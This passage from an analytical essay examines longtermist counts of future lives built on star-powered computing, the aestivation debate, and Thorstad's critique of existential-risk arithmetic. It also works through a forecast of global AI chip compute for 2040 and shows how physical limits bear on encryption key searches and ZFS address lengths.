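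Bostrom argues that he can use our physics to estimate the simulators' computing power, even if their physics is unknown, because the estimate has to hold only if we are not simulated. In that case our physics is the real physics, and 10^42 operations per second is evidence about what civilisations like ours could do. If we are simulated, the third alternative is already true and the argument does not depend on the estimate.

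## Counts of future lives

Bostrom used the same star-powered computer in another 2003 argument, about how many lives people lose by delaying space settlement. His later total of 10^58 lives now appears often in writing on *longtermism*, the view that the effects of today's actions on the far future matter a great deal. Each total is a number of stars multiplied by a computing speed and divided by the computing needs of one brain, so readers can check and replace each input.

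### Bostrom's 10^38 lives per century

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, considered the starlight that goes unused while humanity stays on Earth. He estimated its cost in lives as follows:

- The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains the Milky Way, has about 10^13 stars.
- Each star can power 10^42 operations per second, Bradbury's figure for a matrioshka brain, which makes 10^55 for the supercluster.
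- A human brain performs about 10^17 operations per second or fewer, so the supercluster could run 10^38 minds at once.

If each mind lives for a century, a century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives. That is 3 × 10^28 fewer lives for each second of delay, which Bostrom rounds to 10^29.

Bostrom wrote of "potential" lives and intended the total as a lower bound. He rejected an earlier estimate of 10^46 lives per century because it assumed that a civilisation could put all the entropy the supercluster generates to good use, which no known technology comes close to doing. He preferred to count only technologies "for whose feasibility a strong case has already been made". This replaced something like a ceiling with a design estimate and lowered the total by eight orders of magnitude. For readers who doubt that computers can have minds, he gave a biological version in which ten billion people live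 around each star, for a total of 10^23 people and a loss of more than 10^13 lives per second.

The digital total doesn't require computers more efficient than the human brain, though it does assume that a computer can be a mind. The Sun's output of 4 × 10^26 watts, divided among 10^25 minds, gives each one 40 watts, and a human brain runs on 20.

Bostrom's main conclusion doesn't depend on the number of lives either. He argued that reducing the risk of never settling space matters far more than settling it sooner. Suppose a settled supercluster would hold *n* lives per year for *T* years. A delay of *d* years loses *nd* lives, and raising the probability of success by one percentage point gains 0.01*nT* expected lives. These are equal when *d* = 0.01*T*, whatever the value of *n*. If *T* is a billion years, one percentage point offsets a delay of ten million years, whether a star supports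 10^25 minds or ten billion people.

### The 10^58 lives in Superintelligence

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, extended the count to every star that spacecraft could reach before the expansion of the universe carries the rest away. Pablo (2022), in an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the range as 10^18 to 10^20 stars. Bostrom's total uses the upper end:

- Near the Landauer limit, the light of one star can power about 10^47 operations per second.
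- A typical star shines for about 10^18 seconds, so 10^20 stars can power 10^85 operations.
- Emulating one brain takes 10^18 operations per second, or about 10^27 for a life of 100 years.

Dividing 10^85 by 10^27 gives 10^58 lives. Bostrom wrote that "at least" this many were at stake, "though the true number is probably larger", because reversible computers or a colder universe would allow more. His estimate for biological lives was 10^35.

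The words "at least" have weaker support here than in 2003. For an irreversible computer at room temperature, 10^47 operations per second from one star is close to the ceiling, and no worked-out design, Drexler's included, comes near it. That ceiling is also measured in bit erasures, and each operation of an emulation would erase many bits in an ordinary computer. To treat 10^58 as a lower bound, a reader has to assume large-scale reversible computing or something equally good. The same division that gave 40 watts per mind in *Astronomical Waste* gives 0.004 watts here, about 1/5,000 of what a brain uses.

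Later writing does not always keep Bostrom's qualifications. A commenter on *Nick Bostrom: How Big Is the Cosmic Endowment*, a reprint of the calculation on LessWrong, calls 10^58 "a conservative lower bound". *strong longtermism is simply correct*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, keeps the word "could" but concludes that nearly all the expected impact of our actions falls on future people. That conclusion also requires estimates of how likely those people are to exist and how likely our actions are to affect them.

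Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* also uses 10^42 operations per second for each star, and estimates 10^54 years of good life, a figure it labels "extreme handwaving". It attributes the 10^42 to surrounding a star with solar panels but omits the efficiency assumption behind the number. Its estimate for a brain, 10^11 neurons with 1,000 synapses each and 100 operations per synapse per second, comes to 10^16 operations per second. That allows 10^26 lives per star, not the 10^25 it gives.

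### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, estimated how much a civilisation could gain by waiting to compute. Under the Landauer limit, a joule can erase more bits in colder surroundings. As the universe expands, the radiation that fills space will cool from 2.7 kelvin now to a minimum of about 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvin in 1.4 trillion years, and the same energy could then erase 10^30 times as many bits. The mass-energy of the Earth, used at that temperature, would allow more computation than the mass-energy of the observable universe would today.

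Sandberg and colleagues proposed that astronomers may see no aliens because early civilisations claimed their territory and then *aestivated*, or slept through a hot season.

The factor of 10^30 comes from comparing two temperatures, and a working civilisation would gain much less because its own waste heat keeps it warm. In the main example from Sandberg and colleagues, a civilisation the size of a supercluster uses 1.8 × 10^62 joules. If it has to finish before protons decay, in about 10^33 years, it runs at 7.6 × 10^-6 kelvin. They report 10^80 erasures for this case, but their own energy and temperature give 2.5 × 10^90, about 400,000 times as many as the same energy would allow at 2.7 kelvin. The version they call more realistic runs at 10^-8 kelvin and achieves 10^93 erasures, about 300 million times as many as at 2.7 kelvin. To gain a factor of 10^30, a civilisation would have to pause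 for 10^17 years after every erasure.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argued that there is no reason to wait. In their account, erasure uses up *negentropy*, the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of the maximum for its energy, and one bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature. Sandberg and colleagues had assumed that the unwanted entropy must go into the background radiation, but it can go into any matter that has not yet reached equilibrium.

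An engine running between two blocks of metal, one at 400 kelvin and the other at 200, can power a machine that erases bits and puts their entropy into the colder block. If each block takes one joule to warm by one kelvin, the engine can run until both are at 300 kelvin. By then their total entropy has risen by ln(300²/(400 × 200)), or 0.118 joules per kelvin, enough for 1.2 × 10^22 erasures. This number does not depend on the temperature of space, so the owner of the blocks gains nothing by waiting for space to cool.

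Waiting does pay once everything within reach has settled to a single temperature *T*ᵣ and the only remaining difference is with the background, at temperature *T*. If the matter has heat capacity *C*, the number of possible erasures is

(*C*/*k* ln 2) × (*T*ᵣ/*T* − 1 − ln(*T*ᵣ/*T*)).

With matter ten times as hot as the background, the second bracket is 6.7. If the background first cools a thousandfold, the bracket is about 9,990, roughly 1,500 times as large. A civilisation that keeps using up the temperature difference as it appears gets almost nothing after the first round. But Bennett and colleagues concluded that this situation arises only after the civilisation has taken control of all accessible matter and used it up. Even then, it could put off the wait by enclosing some of the background radiation in insulated containers and using it as another reservoir.

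Sandberg confirmed that Bennett and colleagues had summarised the original argument fairly, but he and his co-authors on the aestivation paper did not endorse the model built from it. Hanson adds in the blog post *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* that running computers slowly does save negentropy, which is a reason to start early.

The correction removes the reason for aliens to be inactive now. It doesn't rule out a large gain at the very end, since a civilisation can use its negentropy today and still wait for the universe to cool afterwards. Bennett and colleagues were unsure whether that gain would remain in a realistic model of an expanding universe, in which the radiation thins out and insulation is imperfect. Multiplying 10^58 lives by 10^30 therefore has little support.

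### From possible lives to expected lives

Bostrom's totals count lives that could exist. Newberry (2021) points this out in *How many lives does the future hold?*, written for the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, and tries to estimate the expected number. The expected number is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

Newberry's estimates for digital minds don't use a computing limit at all. They assume that computers will turn energy into conscious life about as efficiently as the brain does, at 20 watts per mind, and that 1% of sunlight is available for the purpose. The Sun could then support about 10^23 minds at once. (For the Earth, Newberry gives 140 trillion, which comes from dividing by 12 watts. Dividing by 20 gives about 87 trillion.)

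If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for a mind, running one on 20 watts requires 5 × 10^13 operations per joule. That is about 30 times the efficiency of a 2026 Rubin system at 16-bit precision, but a sixth of the limit Ho and colleagues estimated for conventional chips. If a mind needs 10^17 FLOP/s, conventional chips can't reach the required efficiency, and the estimate requires something closer to Drexler's machine.

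| Source | Minds per Sun-like star | Starlight per mind (W) |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, *Astronomical Waste* | 10^25 | 40 |
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | 10^29 | 0.004 |
| Newberry | 10^23 | About 2,000, of which 20 reach the mind |

Newberry then multiplied the number of lives per century by the number of centuries in several scenarios, and called most of the inputs conservative.

| Scenario | Biological lives | Digital lives |
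|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^27 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^36 | 10^45 |
| All reachable galaxies | 10^45 | 10^54 |

The headline result of 10^30 expected lives is hard to reconcile with the table, because even a one-in-a-million chance of the largest scenario would add 10^48 lives to the expectation. For the total to be only 10^30, that scenario would need a probability below 10^-24, yet Newberry argues that nobody should treat the chance of reaching other galaxies as negligible.

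Newberry's estimate for a sceptical reader is about 100,000 times higher than its printed inputs support. This reader sees a 1 in 10,000 chance of settling the Solar System and no chance of going further, and expects a trillionth of all resources to go to digital minds a billion times as efficient as people. Newberry reports 10^28 expected lives, but the printed inputs give 10^-4 × 10^27, or 10^23, biological lives and about 10^20 digital ones.

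Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, used most of these scenarios but relied on much lower totals. They thought any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future beings is "at least 10^24", and probably much more. They also used a low estimate of 10^18, which corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System, and a restricted estimate of 10^14, which excludes digital minds and space settlement.

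### Changing the inputs

A short formula reproduces the *Superintelligence* total and allows a reader to change it:

lives = stars × watts per star × operations per joule × seconds / operations per life.

Each row in the next table keeps the changes from the rows above. The efficiency falls first to Drexler's figure and then to that of a 2026 Rubin system at 16 bits. The brain requirement rises from 10^18 to 10^21 operations per second, Carlsmith's cautious upper value. The one-in-a-million probability that anybody ever builds such machines on this scale is an illustration, since it cannot be derived from any physical limit.

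| Change | Lives |
|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* inputs, without rounding up | 3 × 10^57 |
| Drexler's efficiency | 10^53 |
| Rubin's efficiency | 2 × 10^49 |
| 10^21 operations per second for each brain | 2 × 10^46 |
| One-in-a-million probability | 2 × 10^40 expected |
| The Sun only, for its remaining five billion years | 3 × 10^19 expected |
| 10^30 operations per second for each brain | 3 × 10^10 expected |

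The first four changes remove 17 orders of magnitude, so the claim that at least 10^58 lives are at stake no longer holds. The resulting number is still far above Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate. It falls below their restricted estimate only if people never leave the Solar System and emulating a brain requires close to the most demanding level of detail. Even then, the biological lives remain, because none of these changes affects them.

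### How large the number has to be

Bostrom argued that only the enormous size of his totals matters, not their exact values. Greaves and MacAskill made this precise by comparing ways to reduce the risk of human extinction with insecticide-treated bednets, which save about 0.025 lives for every $100. If $100 lowers the probability of extinction by *q*, and the future would otherwise hold *N* expected lives, it saves *qN* lives on average. Dividing 0.025 by *q* gives the smallest *N* at which the $100 saves as many lives as it would if spent on bednets.

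| Use of the money | *q* for each $100 | Lives saved if *N* = 10^14 | Smallest sufficient *N* |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's past survey of large asteroids | 5 × 10^-16 | 0.05 | 5 × 10^13 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 3 × 10^-19 | 0.00003 | 8 × 10^16 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 2 × 10^-16 | 0.02 | 1.3 × 10^14 |
| Making advanced AI safer | 10^-12 | 100 | 2.5 × 10^10 |

The largest number in the last column is 41 orders of magnitude below 10^58. If ten billion people live on Earth each century for the next billion years, there will be 10^17 lives, enough for every row. Someone who accepts the other premises could therefore ignore all estimates of star-powered computers and still put extinction risk first. This is the best reply to a critic who finds an error of twenty orders of magnitude in one of the totals.

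The weak inputs are the chance of catastrophe and how much spending reduces it. Work on AI safety looks best by a wide margin, but Greaves and MacAskill admit that no hard quantitative evidence exists for it. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and that $1 billion would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. If the money were ten thousand times less effective, there would have to be 2.5 × 10^14 future lives for AI safety spending to match spending on bednets, which is more than their restricted estimate allows.

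### Large scenarios and small probabilities

The expected number of future lives depends mostly on the largest scenario a person takes seriously, however weak the evidence for it. A 1% chance of Newberry's largest scenario contributes 10^52 lives, compared with 10^14 for a biological future on Earth. The two would contribute equally only if the chance of the largest scenario were 10^-40.

Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge this, but they think it would be overconfident to give space settlement or digital minds almost no chance when science knows of no obstacle to either. They ask whether a reader would be as surprised to learn that our descendants had spread across many solar systems as to win the lottery. The comparison is a good reason not to use a probability of 10^-40, but it helps much less in choosing between 10^-2 and 10^-12, which changes the expected total by ten orders of magnitude.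 Their lower estimates are a more convincing answer, because with them most of the argument no longer depends on that choice.

A related objection is that maximising expected value can favour absurd gambles, a problem philosophers call *fanaticism*. A 10^-40 chance of securing 10^58 lives has an expected value of 10^18 lives, so it ranks above certainly saving all eight billion people alive today. Critics take such results as a reason to ignore extremely small probabilities or give them less weight. Greaves and MacAskill concede that their argument may depend on giving small probabilities their full weight.

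Much of the difficulty disappears when a whole society makes the decision. On their figures, spending $1 billion on AI safety lowers the risk by one in 100,000, and spending $250 billion on pandemics lowers it by about one in two million. Safety regulators deal with probabilities this small. However, *N* can also include a tiny probability, as in the low estimate, which assumes a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System.

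The restricted estimate of 10^14 future lives avoids this. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper derives it from a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts for the billion years during which the Earth stays habitable, with at least ten billion lives per century. A reader who distrusts probabilities much smaller than 0.1% can still use this estimate, but under it only the AI work and the completed asteroid survey do more good than bednets.

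### Thorstad on how long humanity will last

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) criticized the calculations behind *N* but accepted, for the sake of argument, that more happy lives are better. The journal *Ethics* published the paper in 2024 as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*.

Thorstad began with Bostrom's 2013 claim that if the Earth could support 10^16 future lives, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^-8, saves 10^8 lives on average. He objected that this treats the risk over the next billion years as a single event, when humanity has to survive ten million separate centuries. For the chance of surviving them all to reach even 10^-8, the risk in each century must be below about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6). Many longtermists put the risk for this century at 15–20%, about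 100,000 times higher. A reduction that looks tiny over a billion years may therefore require enormous reductions in every century, most of which people alive today cannot bring about.

His second objection is that preventing one catastrophe leaves people exposed to all the others. If the risk of extinction is *r* in every century, humanity can expect to complete (1 − *r*)/*r* more centuries. That is four centuries when *r* is 20% and 99 when it is 1%. Removing one danger gains less when the others are greater, so pessimism about the future weakens the case for reducing a particular risk.

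Thorstad applied both points to a study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, from which Greaves and MacAskill took their pandemic figures. The study estimates the benefit if $250 billion of spending reduced the risk of human extinction from a pandemic by 1%. If the spending affects only this century's risk, *b*, and ten billion people live through each century, surviving this century is worth about 10^12/*r* years of life. The spending therefore gains 0.01*b* × 10^12/*r* years, and each year costs 25*r*/*b* dollars. The study used three models to estimate *b*.

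| Model | Original cost per year of life | If *r* = 20% | If *r* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.125–5 | $250–1,000 | $13–50 |
| 2 | $31–1,600 | $60,000–3.1 million | $3,000–150,000 |
| 3 | $18–50 | $35,000–100,000 | $1,800–5,000 |

Thorstad's benchmark for the best health charities is about $100 per year of life. After the correction, only the first model gives a lower cost, and only when the total risk is low.

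Greaves and MacAskill's table gives a similar result for other spending. With *r* at 20% and ten billion lives per century, the future holds about 4 × 10^10 expected lives. Every $100 spent on AI safety would then save 0.04 lives, barely more than bednets, and the other three uses of the money would save less than a thousandth as many lives as bednets. With so few expected lives, the argument depends entirely on the guesses about AI.

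A constant risk in each century would reduce the computing totals even more. Light takes about 100,000 years, or 1,000 centuries, to cross the Milky Way. With a 20% risk per century, the chance of lasting that long is 0.8^1000, or about 10^-97, which makes even 10^58 lives negligible. With a 1% risk, the chance is 4 × 10^-5, and the total falls by less than five orders of magnitude. Changing the assumed risk from 20% to 1% therefore affects the total more than the whole difference between a Rubin chip and the Landauer limit.

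Thorstad names the main reply, the *time of perils* hypothesis that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level. The hypothesis can matter even if it is unlikely. If it is true and the risk falls to one in a million per century, the future lasts a million centuries on average. At ten billion lives per century, a 1% chance of that future contributes 10^14 expected lives, which equals the restricted estimate. Space settlement might also lower the risk, because a disaster in one solar system need not reach another, but some dangers, such as war or hostile AI, could spread as far as the settlers do. The disagreement is therefore about whether people have good reason to expect lasting safety, and physical limits on computation provide no evidence either way.

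His third objection is that people may not fill the space available to them, as Bostrom and Newberry mostly assume they will. A planet that could support ten billion people may hold far fewer. Greaves and MacAskill note that fertility falls as countries become richer, and that some researchers expect the population to decline after 2100. Digital minds could copy themselves quickly, so fertility would not limit them in the same way. Their number would depend on who controls the computers and what those owners want, which a star's power output doesn't determine.

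### Whether the lives count

Every total above 10^45 in these works relies on digital minds. Greaves and MacAskill argue that the leading theories in the philosophy of mind allow consciousness in a computer, and they think it plausible that such beings would matter at least as much as people. *The Abstraction Fallacy*, among others, denies that computation can produce experience. Giving digital consciousness a 1% chance lowers the expected total by only two orders of magnitude. Ruling it out still leaves Bostrom's 10^35 biological lives, or Newberry's 10^14 on Earth alone.

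A more fundamental objection is that creating happy people may not be a moral gain at all. Bostrom discussed this in 2003 as a *person-affecting* view, which gives weight mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway. If some people alive at the time could live long enough to benefit from space settlement, he thought someone with this view should care about speed as well as safety. If none could, sudden extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. That would be a disaster roughly as large as world poverty or disease, regardless of how many minds a star could power.

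## How to make a forecast that respects the limits

A forecast of computing power starts from the machines people have already built and estimates how far the total can grow. Physical limits come in late, mostly to rule out impossible answers. The procedure has six steps:

1. Name the quantity, its unit and the date.
2. Find the latest measured value and its recent growth.
3. Work out what will hold growth back by that date: electricity, chip supply, money or demand.
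4. Use physical limits to discard values that no machine could reach.
5. Give an explicit probability to any technology that exists only as a design.
6. Report a range, with the chance that the true value falls inside it.

The example below applies these steps to the combined peak speed of all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2040.

### The starting point and its growth

Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* gives totals in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip on 8-bit numbers, not counting operations skipped because they involve zeros.

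Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Together, these chips can perform 4 × 10^22 operations per second. Perhaps only 12 to 16 million were running then, because new chips take months to install.

The total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI reports that additions have grown more slowly, at about 2.5× a year since 2024, after a surge of roughly 6× in 2023. If that rate holds, the total's growth will slow towards 2.5× a year. Over 15 years, growth of 3× a year gives a total 15 times larger than growth of 2.5×, a much bigger difference than a factor-of-two error in the starting point would make.

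The trend also depends on which quantity is measured. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6× in a year while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6×, because agents also depend on memory and on the links between chips. If both rates lasted five years, the first would grow about 17 times as much as the second. One company's growth is also a poor guide to growth in the world's computing power. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4× a year through 2025, partly because its share of the world's chips was rising, which cannot continue past 100%.

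### What holds growth back

If the total tripled every year until 2040, it would reach 6 × 10^29 operations per second. A forecaster can check whether that is possible by calculating how much electricity it would need.

AI data centres had a power capacity of about 30 gigawatts (GW) in late 2025, and the energy efficiency of AI hardware has been improving by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Fifteen years at that rate would make chips 156 times as efficient, but tripling computing power every year over the same period would still require 2.8 million GW. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. That implies average world electricity use of about 3,600 GW. The extrapolation would pass that level in early 2032, and by late 2040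 it would require nearly 800 times as much.

No law of physics rules out the extrapolation, since 2.8 million GW is less than 2% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. But people would have to build and pay for the power stations.

The obstacles of 2026 are a weak guide to those of 2040, because fourteen years is long enough to build factories and power lines. The IEA lists shortages of grid connections, gas turbines and advanced chips, and expects the shortage of fast memory for AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) argues that electricity supply in the United States will probably keep up with demand, because energy costs little compared with the chips, and operators who can afford the chips can pay for power. The AI company xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre into operation in 122 days.

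Money looks harder to find. Epoch AI estimates spending on AI chips and data centres in 2026 at nearly $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending by five of the largest technology companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They can borrow, but lenders will want evidence that customers will pay for the output. Epoch AI concludes that growth of 4× a year could continue only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

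### An estimate for 2040

The combined speed of all AI chips equals their power supply multiplied by their efficiency. In late 2025, they performed 4 × 10^22 operations per second on 3 × 10^10 watts, including the power for cooling and networking, which gives an efficiency of 1.3 × 10^12 operations per joule.

A reasonable central assumption is that efficiency improves by 30% a year until 2040, with 20% and 40% as the low and high values. The high value continues the historical trend. The other two allow for a slowdown as chips approach the limits of their technology and designers run out of shorter number formats. Efficiency in 2040 would then be 2 × 10^13 operations per joule at 20% a year, 7 × 10^13 at 30% and 2 × 10^14 at 40%.

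Ho and colleagues' estimate of the physical limit for conventional chips is equivalent to about 1.2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per joule. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to get the power of a whole facility, so the limit for a facility is 4.7 × 10^14 operations per joule. The high assumption comes within a factor of about two of that limit and would cross it in 2043. Anyone who extends the 40% trend to 2050 therefore has to name the technology that will replace conventional chips.

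For power, 400 GW is a plausible central value, with 100 and 2,000 GW as the low and high ones:

- At 100 GW, AI uses about as large a share of the world's electricity as the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030.
- At 400 GW, power capacity grows by 19% a year from 2025 and reaches about a ninth of the world's average consumption in 2030.
- At 2,000 GW, AI uses more than half as much electricity as the world will consume in 2030, which makes sense only if AI has transformed the economy.

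Multiplying the central values, 4 × 10^11 and 7 × 10^13, gives about 3 × 10^25 operations per second, nearly 700 times the total at the end of 2025.

These ranges are judgements. Suppose each has an 80% chance of containing the true value. Multiplying the two low values gives 2 × 10^24 and the two high values 4 × 10^26, but that range is too wide for 80%, because the two inputs are unlikely to both be extreme in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the distances from the central value, measured in orders of magnitude, combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. The 80% range for the total is then 4 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^26.

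Spending can be used to check this range. The total grew by about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, so additions in 2026 should be about 33 million if they grow 2.5-fold. Suppose spending then stays at $1 trillion a year, a dollar continues to buy 30% more computing each year, and chips last five years. The world would have about 4 billion H100-equivalents by the end of 2040, or 8 × 10^24 operations per second, which is in the lower part of the range. Reaching the central estimate would take over $3 trillion a year, and reaching the top would take about $23 trillion, roughly a fifth of current world output. The top of the range is too high for a reader who thinks an economic transformation on that scale is less than 10% likely.

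### Which assumptions matter

The estimate does not use Lloyd's ceiling. At one kilogram of hardware per 2,500 watts, as with a Rubin processor, a 400 GW system weighs 1.6 × 10^8 kilograms, and Lloyd's ceiling for that mass is 9 × 10^58 operations per second. If the true ceiling were ten orders of magnitude lower, it would still be more than 23 orders of magnitude above the central estimate. Counting each 8-bit operation as a million elementary changes of state would narrow that gap to 17 orders of magnitude.

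The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Operations per second in 2040 |
|---|---|
| Central estimate: 400 GW, efficiency up 30% a year | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| Lloyd's ceiling ten orders of magnitude lower | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| 100 GW | 7 × 10^24 |
| 2,000 GW | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| Efficiency up 20% a year | 8 × 10^24 |
| Efficiency up 40% a year | 8 × 10^25 |

A forecaster who has a spare week should therefore spend it on power stations, chip roadmaps and company accounts.

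Reversible chips and Drexler's mechanical computers need separate treatment, because no trend in existing hardware covers them. Suppose there is a 2% chance that some such technology replaces conventional chips by 2040 and makes computing 100 times as efficient as the central forecast assumes. The probability is a guess, but it has to be low, because the best evidence so far is a saving of about 29% on a simple circuit, and the new technology would need its own factories within 14 years.

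Adding a 2% chance that an unproven technology multiplies computing power by 100 hardly changes the central estimate, and it raises the top of the 80% range by only about a fifth. But it triples the average over all outcomes, because 0.98 + 0.02 × 100 is about 3. Two-thirds of that average comes from a guess about a machine nobody has built. Publishing only the average hides this from the reader, so it is better to report the range and list the unproven technology separately.

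### How published forecasts compare

Most published forecasts stop at or before 2030. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the near future of AI, projected that compute would grow 2.25× a year and reach a total of 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. It calculated the growth rate by multiplying improvement in chips (1.35×) by growth in production (1.65×), so readers can challenge each factor separately. Reaching 100 million from 20 million at the end of 2025 would take growth of 2.24× a year, so the forecast looks attainable and perhaps low.

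Forecasts of power demand in 2030 differ more. The IEA expects the electricity use of AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use* says they will then use about as much as all other data centres. That would be half of the 950 terawatt-hour total, or an average of 54 GW worldwide. Ostrovsky says that AI data centres in the United States alone could need 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues. Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training* reports an earlier forecast of more than 50 GW for the United States, by Epoch AI and the power industry's research institute EPRI.

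The estimates differ partly because one measures capacity and the other measures use, and data centres do not run at full power all the time. The rest of the difference comes from method. The IEA looks at the whole supply chain and thinks bottlenecks make the more aggressive scenarios less likely, while the 100 GW estimate comes from extending a trend. Even that estimate assumes that growth will slow somewhat. Ostrovsky reports that the power needs of data centres have roughly doubled every year, and at that rate 30 GW worldwide would pass 900 GW by the end of 2030.

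Beyond 2030 there is much less to compare. The IEA says only that demand could exceed its central projection if suppliers remove the bottlenecks and energy-hungry uses of AI spread. Shiller's totals for 2050, from 10^23 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP/s, span the whole 2040 range, even allowing for the different unit. Kurzweil's curve does not fit that range, because it gives a single $1,000 computer 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s, more than the central estimate for all the world's AI chips combined in 2040.

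### Where a ceiling settles the question

Ceilings are most useful for showing that something can't happen. For example, an attacker with no better way to break encryption has to try every possible key, and Bremermann's limit gives the highest rate at which a machine could do this if it processes at least one bit per key.

A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Bremermann's limit, could process about 8 × 10^74 bits per second. A 256-bit key has 2^256, or 1.2 × 10^77, possible values, so the computer could try them all in a little over two minutes. A 512-bit key has 1.3 × 10^154 values, and the same search would take about 10^79 seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

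The result for 512-bit keys needs no forecast, because even the most powerful machine Bremermann's limit allows could not complete the search. That limit is too high to prove 256-bit keys safe, but this doesn't show that they are weak. If every AI chip in the central estimate for 2040 could test one key per operation, searching all 256-bit keys would take about 10^44 years. A computer that erased one bit per key at room temperature, using the Sun's entire output at the Landauer limit, would need about 3 × 10^22 years.

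Grover's quantum algorithm breaks the assumption of one bit per key, because it can search a 512-bit key space in about 10^77 steps, but it must run those steps one after another. If each step takes at least 10^-20 seconds, the shortest memory access time that Bledsoe derived from Bremermann's limit for ordinary materials, a single machine would need at least 10^57 seconds. Splitting the search among many machines shortens it only by a factor of the square root of their number. None of these calculations applies to a cipher with a mathematical flaw that lets the attacker skip most of the keys.

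Jeff Bonwick, an engineer at Sun Microsystems, similarly used Lloyd's work to defend the design of ZFS, a file system with 128-bit addresses. Critics thought 64 bits would have been plenty. Bonwick (2004), in *128-bit storage*, replied that some customers already had a petabyte of data, or 2^50 bytes. With capacity doubling every 9 to 12 months, they would reach 2^64 bytes after 14 doublings, in about a decade. This part of his case was a projection, and commenters disputed it. They pointed out that 64-bit systems usually number blocks of at least 512 bytes, which adds nine or more doublings, and doubted that disks could keep improving for so long.

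Bonwick used physics to show that 128 bits would be enough. A full ZFS store would hold 2^140 bits. Dividing by Lloyd's figure of 10^31 bits per kilogram, he got a minimum mass of 136 billion kilograms. At that density all the mass has to be in the form of energy, which comes to 1.2 × 10^28 joules. Heating and evaporating the oceans would take 3.4 × 10^27 joules, so filling the store would require "more energy than boiling the oceans".

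The conclusion holds in practice, but the mass is not a true minimum, because Lloyd's memory figure is an estimate, not an upper limit. Bekenstein's limit for the same kilogram, 1.6 × 10^42 bits, slightly exceeds the 1.4 × 10^42 bits in a full store, so known physics does not rule out a one-kilogram version. The energy figure also refers to energy the machine contains, which filling the store would not use up.

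A more ordinary calculation supports Bonwick's point better. At one bit per atom, a full store would weigh about 10^17 kilograms, a ten-thousandth of the mass of the oceans. A denser technology could reduce that figure, but an engineer choosing an address length doesn't need proof that no such technology will ever exist. Longer addresses add little overhead, and they avoid the serious problem of running out. In the comments, Bonwick called the limits of physics and the limits of current technology "two very different arguments" and found only the first persuasive.

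### From "if" to "then"

In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann described a way of arguing that produces many bad forecasts, using examples from debates about the ethics of nanotechnology. A writer starts with a possibility, such as "if molecular manufacturing is achievable within 20 to 50 years", then says that society must prepare for an age of abundance. By the end of the sentence, the writer treats the possibility as something that is coming, and, in Nordmann's words, "an imagined future overwhelms the present".

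Nordmann objected that such arguments depend on credulity, because nobody checks the "if". He also thought they use up scarce ethical attention on things that may never happen, while present problems go unexamined. Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics* applies the criticism to molecular nanotechnology, the field that produced Drexler's computer.

In one of his footnotes, he distinguishes physical possibility (anything that does not contradict the laws of nature) from technical possibility (what people can build). Lloyd's ceiling concerns only physical possibility, so a forecast based on it alone does not account for technical possibility.

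Nordmann was also suspicious of charts that extend past exponential trends into the future. Moore's law held for decades partly because the computer industry used it as a plan and worked to meet it, which is no reason to treat it as a law of history. He contrasts arguments from such charts with the warning that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if global warming continues. People respond to that warning by asking whether the trend will continue and what could stop it, which are also the right questions to ask about computing trends.

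In 2008 the philosopher Rebecca Roache replied that a ban on speculation would do more harm than good. Ethicists who refused to consider unlikely scenarios would leave scientific progress without guidance and have to abandon some of their most important projects. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, an unlikely outcome can still deserve preparation if it would be bad enough. She thought people should focus on whatever does most to protect what is valuable, whether or not the problem is current.

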